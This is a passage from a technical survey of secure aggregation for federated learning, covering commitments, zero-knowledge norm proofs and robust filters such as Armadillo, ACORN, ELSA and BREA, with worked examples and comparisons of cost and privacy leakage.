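In the first three rows, the server or data holder reads the honest contributions in full, so these results protect clients from outsiders and from each other but not from the server. They show that integrity is compatible with limiting what the final model reveals. The difficulty comes from hiding each update from the party that has to filter it.

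CafCor hides updates from the server to some extent, but only if honest clients keep their seeds secret and the server follows the protocol. If every seed leaked, only each client's own noise would protect its updates, and clients would have to increase that noise to the level of local DP to keep the same guarantee.

Clients could also replace the trusted server with cryptography that does the server's work without revealing their updates. Clipping is the simplest part of that work, because a client can clip its own update and then prove that its norm is within the limit.

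## Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A server can tell clients to clip their updates to a norm bound, a cap on each update's length, but a malicious client will ignore the instruction. To enforce the bound under secure aggregation, the server can require each client to commit to its update in a form the server cannot read, then prove that the committed update obeys the bound. Ideally, the server learns only the sum of the updates and that each one passed.

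### Commitments

A commitment is a short piece of data that fixes a value without revealing it. It must be hiding, so nobody can work out the value from it, and binding, so the client cannot later claim to have fixed a different value. Without binding, a client could send one update and prove the bound for another.

Most of the designs below use Pedersen commitments, which rely on two public numbers, $G$ and $H$. To commit to a value $v$, the client draws a random number $r$ and publishes $G^vH^r$. With $G=2$, $H=3$ and all arithmetic modulo 23, a client could commit to 5 by drawing $r=4$ and publishing 16, the remainder when $2^5\cdot3^4=2{,}592$ is divided by 23. The powers of 2 and 3 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so there are 11 possible values of $v$. Each has exactly one $r$ that gives 16, so someone who sees the 16 learns nothing about which value the client chose.

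Binding depends on an exponent being too hard to find. Modulo 23, the number 3 equals $2^8$. A client that knows this exponent can pass off its commitment to 5, which is 16, as a commitment to 4 with $r=0$, because $2^4$ is also 16. Real systems use groups with about $2^{252}$ elements, where nobody knows a practical way to find the corresponding exponent.

Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them. A commitment to 3 with $r=2$ is $2^3\cdot3^2=72$, or 3 modulo 23. Multiplying it by the earlier commitment, 16, gives 48, or 2 modulo 23, which is a commitment to 8 with $r=6$. The server can therefore do some arithmetic on committed values without opening the commitments. If each entry of a vector has its own public number in place of $G$, a single commitment can hold the whole vector, and the commitment stays the same size however long the vector is.

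### A norm bound as a sum of squares

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. A proof of a true statement passes (completeness), a proof of a false statement almost never does (soundness), and the server learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

To prove a norm bound, clients first round their updates to whole numbers. Suppose the bound is 10, so the squared length can be at most $10^2=100$. The update (3, 5, 4) has a squared length of $9+25+16=50$, which leaves $100-50=50$. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, and computers can find the squares quickly. Here $50=7^2+1^2+0^2+0^2$, so the client extends its update to (3, 5, 4, 7, 1, 0, 0), whose squares add up to exactly 100. A client with the update (9, 5, 4) can't do this, because its squared length is 122, which leaves $-22$, and squares can't add up to a negative number.

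The client now has to prove an equation, which is easier than proving an inequality. The client must also keep the four extra numbers secret, since they would reveal the update's exact length. A simplified version of the proof works as follows.

1. The client commits to the extended vector $v$ and to a random mask, say $d=(1,0,2,0,0,3,1)$. It also commits to $t_1=2\,v\cdot d=22$ and $t_2=d\cdot d=15$.
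2. The server sends a random challenge, say 2.
3. The client reveals $v+2d=(5,5,8,7,1,6,2)$. The server uses the commitments to check that this vector is correct and that its squares add up to $100+2t_1+4t_2$. Both sides are 204.

Real masks are uniformly random modulo a large prime $q$, so the revealed vector leaks no information about $v$. A client whose squares do not add up to 100 can pass only if the two sides agree at the server's challenge. Because the client fixed its numbers beforehand, they agree for at most two of the $q$ possible challenges.

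Two refinements make this practical. First, the client can compute the challenge itself by hashing its commitments, which saves an exchange of messages. Second, because the masked vector is as long as the update, many systems replace it with a proof from the Bulletproofs family, whose size grows only with the logarithm of that length.

### Wraparound

Commitments work modulo $q$, so the proof shows only that the squares add up to 100 modulo $q$. Suppose $q$ is 101 and a client has the oversized update (9, 5, 4), whose squares add up to 122. The client needs four more squares that add up to $-22$, which is the same as 79 modulo 101. Since $79=7^2+5^2+2^2+1^2$, it can append 7, 5, 2 and 1. The squares then add up to 201, which is 100 modulo 101, so the false proof passes.

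To prevent this, the client also proves that all its numbers are too small for their squares to add up to $q$. This is another proof of a bound, but here a very loose bound is enough. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing method called an approximate proof. The client multiplies each entry by a random 0, 1 or $-1$, adds up the results, and reveals the total plus a random mask. If any entry is far too large, the masked total exceeds its limit at least half the time. After 128 such totals, a cheating client has at most a $2^{-128}$ chance of passing.

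The mask must be much larger than the total it hides, so the bound is loose. For 16,384 entries, the method can rule out only values more than about 450,000 times the honest limit. This is too loose to be useful as a norm bound, but it is enough to rule out wraparound because $q$ in Armadillo is a 253-bit prime.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol called LZKSA, in which the encrypted update also serves as the commitment. LZKSA relies on lattice problems, which researchers expect to resist quantum computers, unlike the problem behind Pedersen commitments. To prove that an entry $x$ is at most $B$, the client picks a mask $\mu$, receives a challenge $\gamma$ and replies with $\mu+\gamma x$. The server accepts if the reply is at most $(\gamma+1)B$. A smaller mask gives a tighter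 bound but can expose the update.

With $B=10$, an honest client can be sure of passing only if its mask is at most 10. The check rejects an entry of 11 for every mask of that size only if $\gamma$ is more than 20. But then the mask is always less than half of $\gamma$, so the server can recover the entry by dividing the reply by $\gamma$ and rounding. The check as described therefore reveals the update when it enforces the bound. For example, an entry of 3 with a mask of 7 and a challenge of 25 gives a reply of 82, and $82/25=3.28$, which rounds to 3.

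### RoFL and EIFFeL

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) added proofs of this kind to secure aggregation. They chose norm bounds because rules such as the median would require general-purpose secure computation among the clients, which they considered too resource-intensive to be practical. Each client in RoFL commits to every entry of its update separately and proves the bounds with Bulletproofs. The separate commitments make the messages long.

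*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows more flexible rules. It can enforce any public check on a single update that can be written as additions and multiplications. For example, it can privately run the Zeno++ rule from the SHARE experiments. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and sends one share of each to every other client. The other clients then verify the proof together without any of them seeing the update.

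Some of these verifiers may be malicious. If $m$ clients are malicious, EIFFeL sets the sharing threshold at $m+1$, so their shares alone reveal nothing. The honest clients hold more shares than the server needs, and the server uses the surplus to correct false answers. If no clients drop out, this works as long as fewer than a third of them are malicious.

With 100 clients, 10 of them sending poisoned updates, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per iteration to train a handwritten-digit classifier. The model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. But every client sends shares of its whole update to every other client, so communication grows steeply with the number of clients.

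*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduced the communication. Each client makes one short commitment to its whole update, and the size of the client's proof grows only with the logarithm of the update's length. The table shows how much data each client sends when up to 5% of clients are malicious and up to 5% drop out. Bell and colleagues extrapolated some of the figures for RoFL and EIFFeL.

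| System | 100 clients, 10,000 entries | 1,000 clients, 262,144 entries |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

At an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, sending 94 MB takes 75 seconds, far longer than EIFFeL's 2.4 seconds per iteration. ACORN-detect sends almost no more data than ordinary secure aggregation. Its main overhead is computation, which takes just under 80 seconds on a laptop for an update with 250,000 entries.

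### Aborting a round or finishing it

ACORN has two versions. ACORN-detect aborts the round when it detects that a client has cheated, while ACORN-robust identifies the cheating client, removes its contribution and finishes the round.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that attackers can easily stop training if the protocol can only abort when it detects a bad update. Even when only 1% of clients are malicious, most rounds of 100 clients include at least one attacker, which is enough to force an abort. The model is safe from bad updates but may never finish training.

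Removing a cheating client is difficult because the clients' masks depend on each other. Each client can prove on its own that its update obeys the bound, but showing that the masks cancel requires all the clients. ACORN-detect checks the masks by comparing their total with the clients' commitments. If the check fails, the server can detect that someone cheated but cannot identify who did.

In ACORN-robust, each pair of neighbouring clients must produce identical commitments to the mask they share. If one of the two is honest, a mismatch exposes the other. Two malicious neighbours could collude, so clients must commit to shares of their masks before they learn who their neighbours are. The server then excludes cheating clients over a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the number of clients.

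Ma and colleagues found a flaw in ACORN-detect as published. If an honest client loses its connection between two particular steps, the server lacks the data to check the masks and has to abort, even if nobody cheated. They fix this by adding one more round to the protocol.

### Armadillo

Armadillo (Ma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) removes cheating clients and always takes three rounds. It avoids masks that depend on other clients by using an encryption scheme in which adding the ciphertexts adds both the messages and the keys.

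In a one-entry version with arithmetic modulo 1,000, each client multiplies its secret key by the public number 37, then adds a small random error and 100 times the client's own value.

- Client 1 has the value 2, the key 15 and the error 1. It sends $555+1+200=756$.
- Client 2 has the value 3, the key 20 and the error $-2$. It sends $740-2+300=1{,}038$, or 38.

The server adds 756 and 38 to get 794. If it learns that the keys add up to 35, it can subtract $37\times35=1{,}295$, which is 295 modulo 1,000, to get 499. The nearest multiple of 100 is 500, so the values add up to 5. Without the errors, an attacker who guessed enough entries of a long update could solve a set of linear equations for the key and decrypt the rest.

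The server therefore needs only the sum of the keys. In Armadillo, a key consists of 256 numbers, however long the update is. Each client splits its key into secret shares for a committee of 512 clients, called decryptors. Each decryptor adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server, which reconstructs the sum of the keys from these totals. Up to 75 decryptors can pool their shares without learning any client's key. The server can also correct a limited number of false totals.

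A malicious client could cheat at several points, so each client commits to its key, its update and the shares. It also commits to the leading digits of its errors, which are very large numbers in the real scheme. It then proves four statements:

1. It computed the ciphertext correctly from the committed values.
2. Its errors are small. In the example above, an error of 300 would have the same effect as adding 3 to the value, so without this proof a client could get around the norm bound.
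3. Its update obeys one bound on its length and another on its largest entry.
4. The committed shares belong to the committed key.

The first statement contains one equation per entry. The client proves one random combination of these equations instead of proving each separately. If any equation is false, the combination is almost certain to fail.

A client could still commit to correct shares and send a decryptor something else. If a malicious client sends a valid share to one decryptor and an invalid one to another, the honest decryptors would add up shares from different sets of clients, and their totals would be inconsistent. Decryptors therefore report bad shares to the server, but a malicious decryptor could falsely report an honest client.

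Armadillo solves this by making complaints verifiable. The decryptor reveals the decrypted share and proves that the decryption is correct. The server already has the encrypted share and the commitment, so it can check whether the share matches the commitment, and it removes the client only if they don't match.

Without further protection, this complaint mechanism would leak information. A malicious client working with the server could copy an honest client's encrypted shares and submit them as its own. The copied shares would not match the malicious client's commitments, so the decryptors would complain and reveal the shares. With enough of these shares, the server could reconstruct the honest client's key and decrypt its update. Armadillo ties each encrypted share to a particular client, decryptor and round, so decryptors recognise a copy as invalid and can complain without decrypting it.

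The three rounds are as follows:

1. Each client sends its encrypted update, encrypted shares, commitments and proofs.
2. The server drops clients whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining shares to the decryptors, which return any complaints.
3. The server announces the final list of clients. The decryptors send their totals for that list, and the server decrypts the sum.

Removing a client is simple because no other client's ciphertext depends on its key. Malicious clients can then influence the sum only by choosing which update to submit within the bounds. The guarantee requires that less than a third of the clients, and less than a third of the decryptors, are malicious or drop out. Confidentiality requires the server to be honest-but-curious.

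### The cost of the proofs

Armadillo needs fewer rounds than ACORN-robust but more computation. With 1,000 clients, of which 1% to 10% are malicious, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds to have a 90% chance of finishing. For an update with about 16,000 entries, an Armadillo client computes for about 15 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 processor, compared with an estimated 9 seconds for ACORN-robust. ACORN-robust was published without an implementation, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computation time by counting operations and timing each type.

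Nearly all this time goes into proofs that numbers are small. Proving the bound on the update's length takes 2.1 seconds, and proving the bound on its largest entry takes 5.8 seconds because every entry needs its own squares. Armadillo saves some work by using three squares per entry instead of four. If an entry $x$ is at most $B$, then $4(B^2-x^2)+1$ is always a sum of three squares. For example, when $B=10$ and $x=3$, this expression is $365=10^2+11^2+12^2$. A similar proof for the encryption errors takes 6.2 seconds and accounts for most of Armadillo's extra computation.

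Using fewer rounds saves more time than the extra proofs take. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose 3.3% of clients per round over three rounds but only 1.1% over nine, so with more rounds the server must also wait longer in each round for slow clients. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the server waited 12 seconds per round in Armadillo and at least 22.5 seconds in ACORN-robust. The whole aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds in Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds in ACORN-robust.

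These figures are for small models. Armadillo's tests stop at about 16,000 parameters, and Ma and colleagues consider very large models out of scope. If computation kept growing in proportion to parameter count, a client training an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters would need about six and a half hours per round on the same thread. Communication would also become a problem. Armadillo sends 32 bytes per entry, so an update with 262,144 entries would take about 8.4 MB, compared with 1.35 MB for all of ACORN-robust's communication in the table.

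The server saves time by checking all the proofs together in one random combination. For updates with about 16,000 entries, each extra client adds about 15 milliseconds, or 15 seconds for 1,000 clients. But a single false proof makes the combined check fail, and the current implementation then checks every proof individually. An attacker who cannot corrupt the sum can therefore still slow the server down.

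### Why privacy proofs fail against a malicious server

Input validation also complicates the security proofs. Cryptographers usually prove confidentiality with a simulator, an imaginary program that is given only the sum of the honest updates. If the simulator can produce messages that look exactly like those of real clients, the real messages cannot reveal more than the sum.

A malicious server complicates this because it can decide which clients to treat as dropped out after it has seen their masked updates. The simulator must therefore produce masked values before it has the total they should add up to. The standard solution treats the hash function that generates the masks as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random output for every new input. The simulator controls these outputs, so it can wait until it has the total and then choose a mask that makes the values add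 up to it.

For example, suppose masks are added modulo 101 and the simulator has sent 27 as a client's masked value. If the sum later requires the client's value to be 4, the simulator sets the mask to 23. If it requires 40, the simulator sets the mask to 88, since $40+88=128$, which is 27 modulo 101.

With input validation, the client must also commit to its mask and prove that it computed the mask correctly. If the simulator has committed to a mask of 23, it cannot later change it to 88, because the commitment is binding. Binding prevents clients from cheating, but it also keeps the simulator from completing the security proof.

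This rules out one method of proof, but the protocols may still be secure for reasons that this method cannot capture. A known way around the obstacle is to use commitments with a trapdoor available only to the simulator. In the earlier example modulo 23, knowing that $3=2^8$ made it possible to open a commitment to 5 as a commitment to 4. A simulator with such a trapdoor could change the mask after committing to it, while real clients could not. Another option is to share whole updates among clients, as EIFFeL does, but this requires much more communication.

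RoFL and ACORN-detect both claim confidentiality against a malicious server. Ma and colleagues object that neither paper formally proves this and that the standard proof method would work only with trapdoor commitments.

Protocols that remove cheating clients have a more concrete problem than the difficulty with random oracles, because a malicious server can abuse the removal process to attack honest clients. In ACORN-robust, the server recovers the masks of clients that misbehave, so it could falsely accuse an honest client and then unmask its update. In Armadillo, the server could forward an honest client's encrypted share to a decryptor with the wrong commitment, and the decryptor would complain and reveal the share. Because of these attacks, both systems guarantee confidentiality only against an honest-but-curious server.

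### Proving a trust weight

A norm bound limits an update's length but not its direction. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called FLTrust that accounts for both. The server computes a reference update on a small public dataset. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The rule then rescales every update to the length of the reference and weights it by its trust score.

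If the reference is (3, 4), an update of (40, 30) has a trust score of 0.96. Rescaling the update to the reference's length gives (4, 3), and multiplying by the trust score gives (3.84, 2.88). An update of (-3, -4) has a trust score of zero, so it has no effect.

The server normally needs to see the updates to calculate their scores. In ByzSFL, each client calculates its own score, encrypts the weighted update and proves that it did both correctly. One server adds up the encrypted updates and a second server decrypts the total, so the updates stay confidential only if the two servers do not collude. The proofs are zk-SNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that stay short and quick to verify however complex the statement is. Each proof is 803 bytes.

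For a model with 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds. RoFL took 122 to 131 seconds, and a version that calculated the scores on encrypted data took 3,224 seconds. Generating a proof took 1 second for 9,000 parameters and 8.4 seconds for 304,000.

The proving times look too low. At 304,000 parameters, encrypting the update took 76 seconds, yet the entire proof, which includes showing that the encryption was correct, supposedly took 8.4 seconds. Proving a computation with a zk-SNARK normally takes much longer than performing it, so the timings may not cover the full statement being proved.

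The rule also has a weakness that the proofs cannot fix. Clients need the reference update to calculate their trust scores, so an attacker knows what its own update has to resemble. It can take the reference and add a malicious vector of the same length at a right angle to it. The result has a trust score of about 0.71, and after rescaling and weighting, its malicious part is still half as long as the reference. This is a counterexample to Fan and colleagues' argument that an arbitrary malicious update would get a low score and have negligible influence.

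### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that an update obeys a rule doesn't show that the client computed the update honestly. If the rule limits an update's length to 10, the update $(-4,-7,-5)$ passes because the squares of its entries add up to 90, which is less than $10^2$. Yet this update points almost exactly opposite to the honest update $(3,5,4)$. A client could also prove that it ran the training program correctly on data it had committed to, but the data could still be false.

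The proof therefore protects only against updates that break the rule. A norm bound of $C$ still allows small shifts that can add up over many rounds. If 1% of clients are malicious, replacing honest updates with theirs can move the average by up to 2% of $C$ per round. Over 50 rounds in the same direction, the total shift can reach $C$, unless the honest updates counteract it. Lycklama and colleagues found that norm bounds stop attacks that depend on a single oversized update but do little against backdoors for rare inputs. A tighter bound restricts attackers more, but it also shortens honest updates.

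These proofs also work only for rules that a client can check using its own update and public information. Fan and colleagues state that their software also supports the median and Krum, but a client cannot apply either rule without seeing the other clients' updates. To apply such a rule to hidden updates, several parties have to compute it together.

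## Running a robust filter on hidden updates

To run a filter such as Krum or the median on hidden updates, several parties can hold secret shares of every update and compute on the shares, or one party can compute on encrypted updates. The overhead depends mainly on which operations the filter needs.

### Adding, multiplying and comparing shares

Adding shared numbers takes no communication, because each holder adds its own pieces. Products are harder. Suppose two servers hold 7 as the pieces 45 and 63, and 10 as 90 and 21, modulo 101 as before. The product is

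$$(45+63)(90+21)=45\cdot90+63\cdot21+45\cdot21+63\cdot90.$$

Each server can compute one of the first two terms alone. The other two terms combine pieces from both servers, and a server that sent its pieces to the other would reveal the hidden numbers.

A Beaver triple solves this. It consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, all secret-shared so that neither server knows them. Here $a=20$, $b=30$ and $c=600$, which is 95 modulo 101.

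| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 45 | 63 | 7 |
| $y$ | 90 | 21 | 10 |
| $a$ | 50 | 71 | 20 |
| $b$ | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| $c$ | 60 | 35 | 95 |

1. Each server subtracts its piece of $a$ from its piece of $x$, and its piece of $b$ from its piece of $y$. The servers exchange the results and learn that $x-a=-13$ and $y-b=-20$.
2. They use the identity $xy=c+(x-a)b+(y-b)a+(x-a)(y-b)$. Server 1 computes $60-13\cdot12-20\cdot50+260=-836$, which is 73 modulo 101. Server 2 leaves out the last term and computes $35-13\cdot18-20\cdot71=-1{,}619$, which is 98.
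3. The servers now hold 73 and 98 as pieces of the product. They add up to 171, which is 70 modulo 101.

The exchanged differences reveal nothing about $x$ and $y$, because they fit every possible pair of values equally well. Each triple can be used safely only once, since masking two numbers with the same $a$ would reveal how far apart they are. The triples do not depend on the data, so the servers can prepare them in advance, as they do in an early two-server design from *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*.

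Comparing hidden numbers takes more work than multiplying them. Neither piece, 45 or 63, is enough on its own to tell that the hidden number is less than 10. To find out, the servers subtract 10 and check the sign of the result, which is its top bit in binary. They compute that bit by adding the two pieces bit by bit while hiding every carry, and each carry takes a product of hidden bits. A single comparison of 64-bit numbers therefore takes dozens of small products.

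With 100 clients and a million parameters, the main operations are as follows.

| Rule | Products | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | None |
| Norm bound | 100 million | 100 |
| Krum | 4.95 billion | Enough to rank 4,950 distances |
| Median | Only those inside the comparisons | 4.95 billion, if the servers compare every pair in every coordinate |

Better sorting methods find the median with fewer comparisons, but still need hundreds per coordinate. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) note in *RFLPA* that the number of rounds existing methods need to rank hidden values grows with the logarithm of the range, which means about 32 rounds for 32-bit values. Most practical designs therefore use norms, distances or similarities instead.

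### Prio3: checking a client's proof on shares

Prio, a system for collecting statistics with two or more servers, avoids most of this interaction by having the client do the multiplications. The client knows its own data, so it can compute every product in the check and send shares of the results. The servers only have to verify them. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the Crypto Forum Research Group, specifies Prio's successor, Prio3.

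Their simplest check is that a hidden number $x$ is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when $x(x-1)=0$. It works roughly like this:

1. The client draws two random numbers and constructs two straight lines. The line $f$ passes through one random number at 0 and through $x$ at 1. The line $g$ passes through the other random number at 0 and through $x-1$ at 1.
2. The client multiplies the lines to get a polynomial $p$, whose value at 1 is $x(x-1)$. It sends each server shares of $x$, the two random numbers and $p$.
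3. The servers pick a random point $t$ that the client could not predict. Each computes its shares of $p(1)$, $f(t)$, $g(t)$ and $p(t)$, which requires only additions and multiplications by public numbers.
4. The servers combine these shares and accept if $p(1)=0$ and $p(t)=f(t)\,g(t)$.

Suppose a client tries to submit $x=5$, with the lines $f(t)=3+2t$ and $g(t)=10-6t$. Their product is $30+2t-12t^2$, which equals 20 at $t=1$, so an honest proof would fail. The client instead sends $p(t)=30+2t-32t^2$, which equals 0 at $t=1$. If the servers pick $t=2$, the product of the lines is $7\cdot(-2)=-14$ but $p(2)=-94$, which exposes the false proof. A false $p$ can agree with the true product at no more than two points, and servers in real systems choose from at least about $2^{64}$ points.

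Prio3 guarantees confidentiality as long as one server is honest, even if all the others collude with malicious clients. Its integrity guarantee requires every server to be honest, because any server can change its share of the total without detection. Adding a third server therefore strengthens confidentiality but also adds another server that could corrupt the total.

Prio3 checks each client's input separately, like the zero-knowledge proofs above, and then adds up the inputs. With a different encoding, a sum can yield an approximate median. Each client sends a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the range containing its value. For the values 2, 3 and 40 and ranges of width 10, the rows add up to (2, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the median lies between 0 and 9. Barnes and colleagues list medians among the statistics that sums can provide, but model training would require very large inputs. With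 100 ranges per parameter, an update with a million parameters becomes 100 million entries. The output also reveals how clients' values are distributed for every parameter.

### Norm checks by two servers

*PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) uses two honest-but-curious servers to imitate the trusted server of central DP. Each client clips its update and sends one share to each server. The servers verify the clipping on the shares, add up the valid updates, and each add Gaussian noise to the total. Neither server knows the other's noise, so the privacy guarantee holds even if one server colludes with every client except the victim.

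If privacy requires noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total in PRECAD contains noise of about $1.41\sigma$. Under local DP, 100 clients would together add $10\sigma$. Malicious clients cannot skip PRECAD's noise because the servers add it, so the group-privacy argument limits their influence on the model. In backdoor experiments, Gu and colleagues found that the noise made the model more robust.

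*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) also uses two servers, but protects confidentiality even if one of them is malicious. Clients send each entry as a fixed number of secret-shared bits. This limits the size of every entry (three bits cannot encode a number above 7, for example) and, with a large enough modulus, prevents wraparound. The servers convert the bits to ordinary shares, square every entry, add up the squares and compare the total with the norm bound, revealing only whether the update passes.

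The squares need a lot of random material, which servers would normally generate together at great expense. In ELSA, each client supplies it instead. Squaring needs only pairs $(a,a^2)$, and a client that knows the pairs used on its own update learns nothing about anyone else's. But a malicious client could send false pairs, so the servers use up one pair to check another. Given $(a,d)$ and $(a',d')$, they pick a random odd $t$, reveal $e=ta-a'$ and test whether

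$$t^2d-d'-2tea+e^2=0.$$

For the correct pairs (4, 16) and (5, 25) with $t=3$, $e$ is 7 and the result is $144-25-168+49=0$. If the client had sent (4, 17), the result would be 9.

A malicious server could tamper with a message so that an error reaches the final sum only if a certain hidden bit is 1, and then infer the bit from the sum. To prevent this, each client computes in advance the messages the servers should exchange while checking its update, and gives both servers a short digest of them. An honest server that sees a mismatch stops processing that client's update. This protection adds 7–25% to the running time. It does not protect integrity, because a malicious server can still falsify the total.

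With 48 clients and 273,000 parameters, a round of ELSA took 7.3 seconds, while RoFL's proofs took 2,229 seconds on similar hardware. Both sent about the same total amount of data. On a simpler check with 100 clients and 500,000 parameters, ELSA took 17 seconds of server time and Prio took 218, but each ELSA server sent 6.4 GB, compared with about 5 KB for Prio. Each ELSA client sent 258 MB, which takes about three and a half minutes at 10 megabits a second. Clients with slow connections can let the servers generate the random material.

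### Adding a test of direction

ELSA limits only the size of updates. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) also tests their direction, in a setting where oilfield sites jointly train a detector of network attacks. Two honest-but-curious servers compute a reference update on a small clean dataset. Using secret shares of each site's update, they check that it is not too large and does not point too far from the reference. They reveal one bit per site, accept or reject.

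The experiments used ten simulated sites and a model with 2,319 parameters. The adaptive attackers knew the rule and sent harmful updates that barely passed both tests. Scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Aggregation | No attack | 30% adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.046 |
| Norm bound only | 0.706 | 0.039 |
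| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | 0.641 |
| MultiKrum, reading every update | 0.690 | 0.693 |

The norm bound alone was useless against these attackers, so nearly all the protection came from the direction test and the extra clipping. MultiKrum may have done better partly because the experimenters designed the attack to exploit PVBRF-ID. PVBRF-ID's filter did not stop backdoors. Without clipping, the trigger worked 100% of the time, and clipping barely changed that unless the attacker also enlarged its update.

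When the servers used the previous round's total as the reference instead of clean data, 20% of sites could gradually steer the reference towards themselves. The servers then rejected 85% of honest updates, and the score fell to 0.012.

PVBRF-ID is less complete than the other two-server designs. Its security arguments are proof sketches that assume ideal comparisons, ideal proofs of entry size, and a trusted dealer for the Beaver triples. The experiments simulated the clipping instead of performing it on shares. Communication was about 19 times that of plain averaging, but this figure includes only a placeholder for the comparisons.

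### One server, with clients holding the shares

Clients can hold the shares themselves, which removes the need for a second server. So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, introduced the first such design, BREA:

1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and sends a share of it to every other client, with a commitment that lets them check the share.
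2. For every pair of updates, each client computes the squared distance between its two shares and sends the result to the server.
3. The server reconstructs the true distances, corrects false answers and uses MultiKrum to select $m$ clients.
4. Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates. The server combines these totals into the sum.

BREA needs no Beaver triples because Shamir shares can be multiplied directly, but multiplication doubles the degree of the polynomial. If $T$ colluding clients must learn nothing, each update needs a polynomial of degree $T$, and a squared distance then has degree $2T$. The server needs $2T+1$ correct answers to reconstruct it, plus two more for each of up to $A$ malicious clients and one for each of up to $D$ dropouts. MultiKrum has its own requirement, so the number of clients $N$ must satisfy

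$$N\ge 2A+1+\max\{m+2,\;D+2T\}.$$

BREA's main test had 40 clients, 12 of them malicious. For those numbers, the formula allows only seven colluding clients, even with no dropouts. Eight clients could reconstruct any honest update from their shares, so if all 12 malicious clients pooled theirs, confidentiality would fail even though the filter could still work.

In that test, So and colleagues found that BREA converged about as fast as plain averaging and reached similar accuracy. The convergence proof assumes that all clients' data comes from the same distribution. Communication is the main obstacle, because every client sends a share as large as its whole update to every other client.

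RFLPA reduces this by packing many entries into one polynomial and by using FLTrust, the same rule as ByzSFL. FLTrust compares each update only with the server's reference. The server sends the reference to the clients, which rescale their updates and compute shares of each update's similarity to it. The rule is still vulnerable to a malicious vector at a right angle to the reference.

Packing creates a privacy problem because a product of packed shares gives the server several partial results instead of one total. For example, the vectors (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1) have a dot product of 6. Computing it two entries at a time gives partial results of 0, 15 and −9, and each gives the server another equation about the hidden update. RFLPA's clients therefore share their partial results again and add them up before the server sees anything.

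For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each client sent about 82.5 MB regardless of the number of clients. This was over 75% less than in BREA, and the reduction reached 99.3% with 2,000 clients. With 100 clients and the same settings, any 31 shares of an update reveal nothing about it.

Mai and colleagues also compared accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. Malicious clients sent large random vectors in one and trained on wrong labels in the other.

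| Method | No attack | 30% send random vectors | 30% use wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76% | 13% | 59% |
| Trimmed mean | 76% | 47% | 56% |
| BREA | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| RFLPA | 74% | 69% | 69% |

These are crude attacks. Large random vectors are easy to recognise, so the results say little about attackers that adapt to the filter.

In *FORTA*, Shahul and Harshan (2025) try to avoid BREA's rounding errors by sharing real numbers hidden with Gaussian noise. An error-correcting code detects false shares, and the server uses the results to adjust Krum's scores. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this version was more robust than standard Krum. The shares come from polynomials of degree $T$, so up to $T$ clients cannot reconstruct an update by pooling their shares.

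FORTA's clients subtract shares but do not square the results. This avoids doubling the degree, but the server then reconstructs the full difference between every pair of updates instead of just the distance. It also learns the sum of the $m$ selected updates, so it can recover any selected update $w_k$:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_j w_j-\sum_j(w_j-w_k)\Big).$$

If the selected clients hold 2 and 3, the server receives their sum, 5, and the first value minus the second, −1. From these it can work out both values. The same method recovers entire updates, up to rounding error, so FORTA as described does not hide updates from the server.

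*Dual Defense* (2025) replaces shares with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers. A single server computes similarities between encrypted updates, and a second phase uses feedback to select which clients to include. Confidentiality in such a design depends on the server never obtaining the decryption key. Computing on encrypted data is also slow, as ByzSFL's tests showed.

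### What the filter reveals

Even a perfectly executed filter has an output, and most of these designs give the server more than the final sum.

| Design | What the server learns about each client |
|---|---|
| PRECAD, ELSA | Whether its update is within the bound |
| PVBRF-ID | Whether its update passes both tests |
| RFLPA | Its similarity to the reference |
| BREA | Its distance from every other client |
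| FORTA | Its full difference from every other client |

Distances alone fix the arrangement of the updates but not its position or direction. If three clients hold the single numbers 2, 3 and 40, and the server learns all the distances and the sum of the first two, the numbers must be either 2, 3 and 40 or 3, 2 and −35. In a model with a million parameters, the arrangement can point in many more directions, so a passive server learns far less.

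A server that colludes with two malicious clients can learn much more. Suppose an honest client holds (3, 5, 4) and the colluding clients submit (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The honest update's squared distances from these are 50 and 41. The first squared distance minus the second is always $2u-1$, where $u$ is the honest client's second entry. Here the difference is 9, so the entry is 5. The same two vectors reveal that entry for every honest client in the round. In a keyboard model, this could show who typed a particular word.

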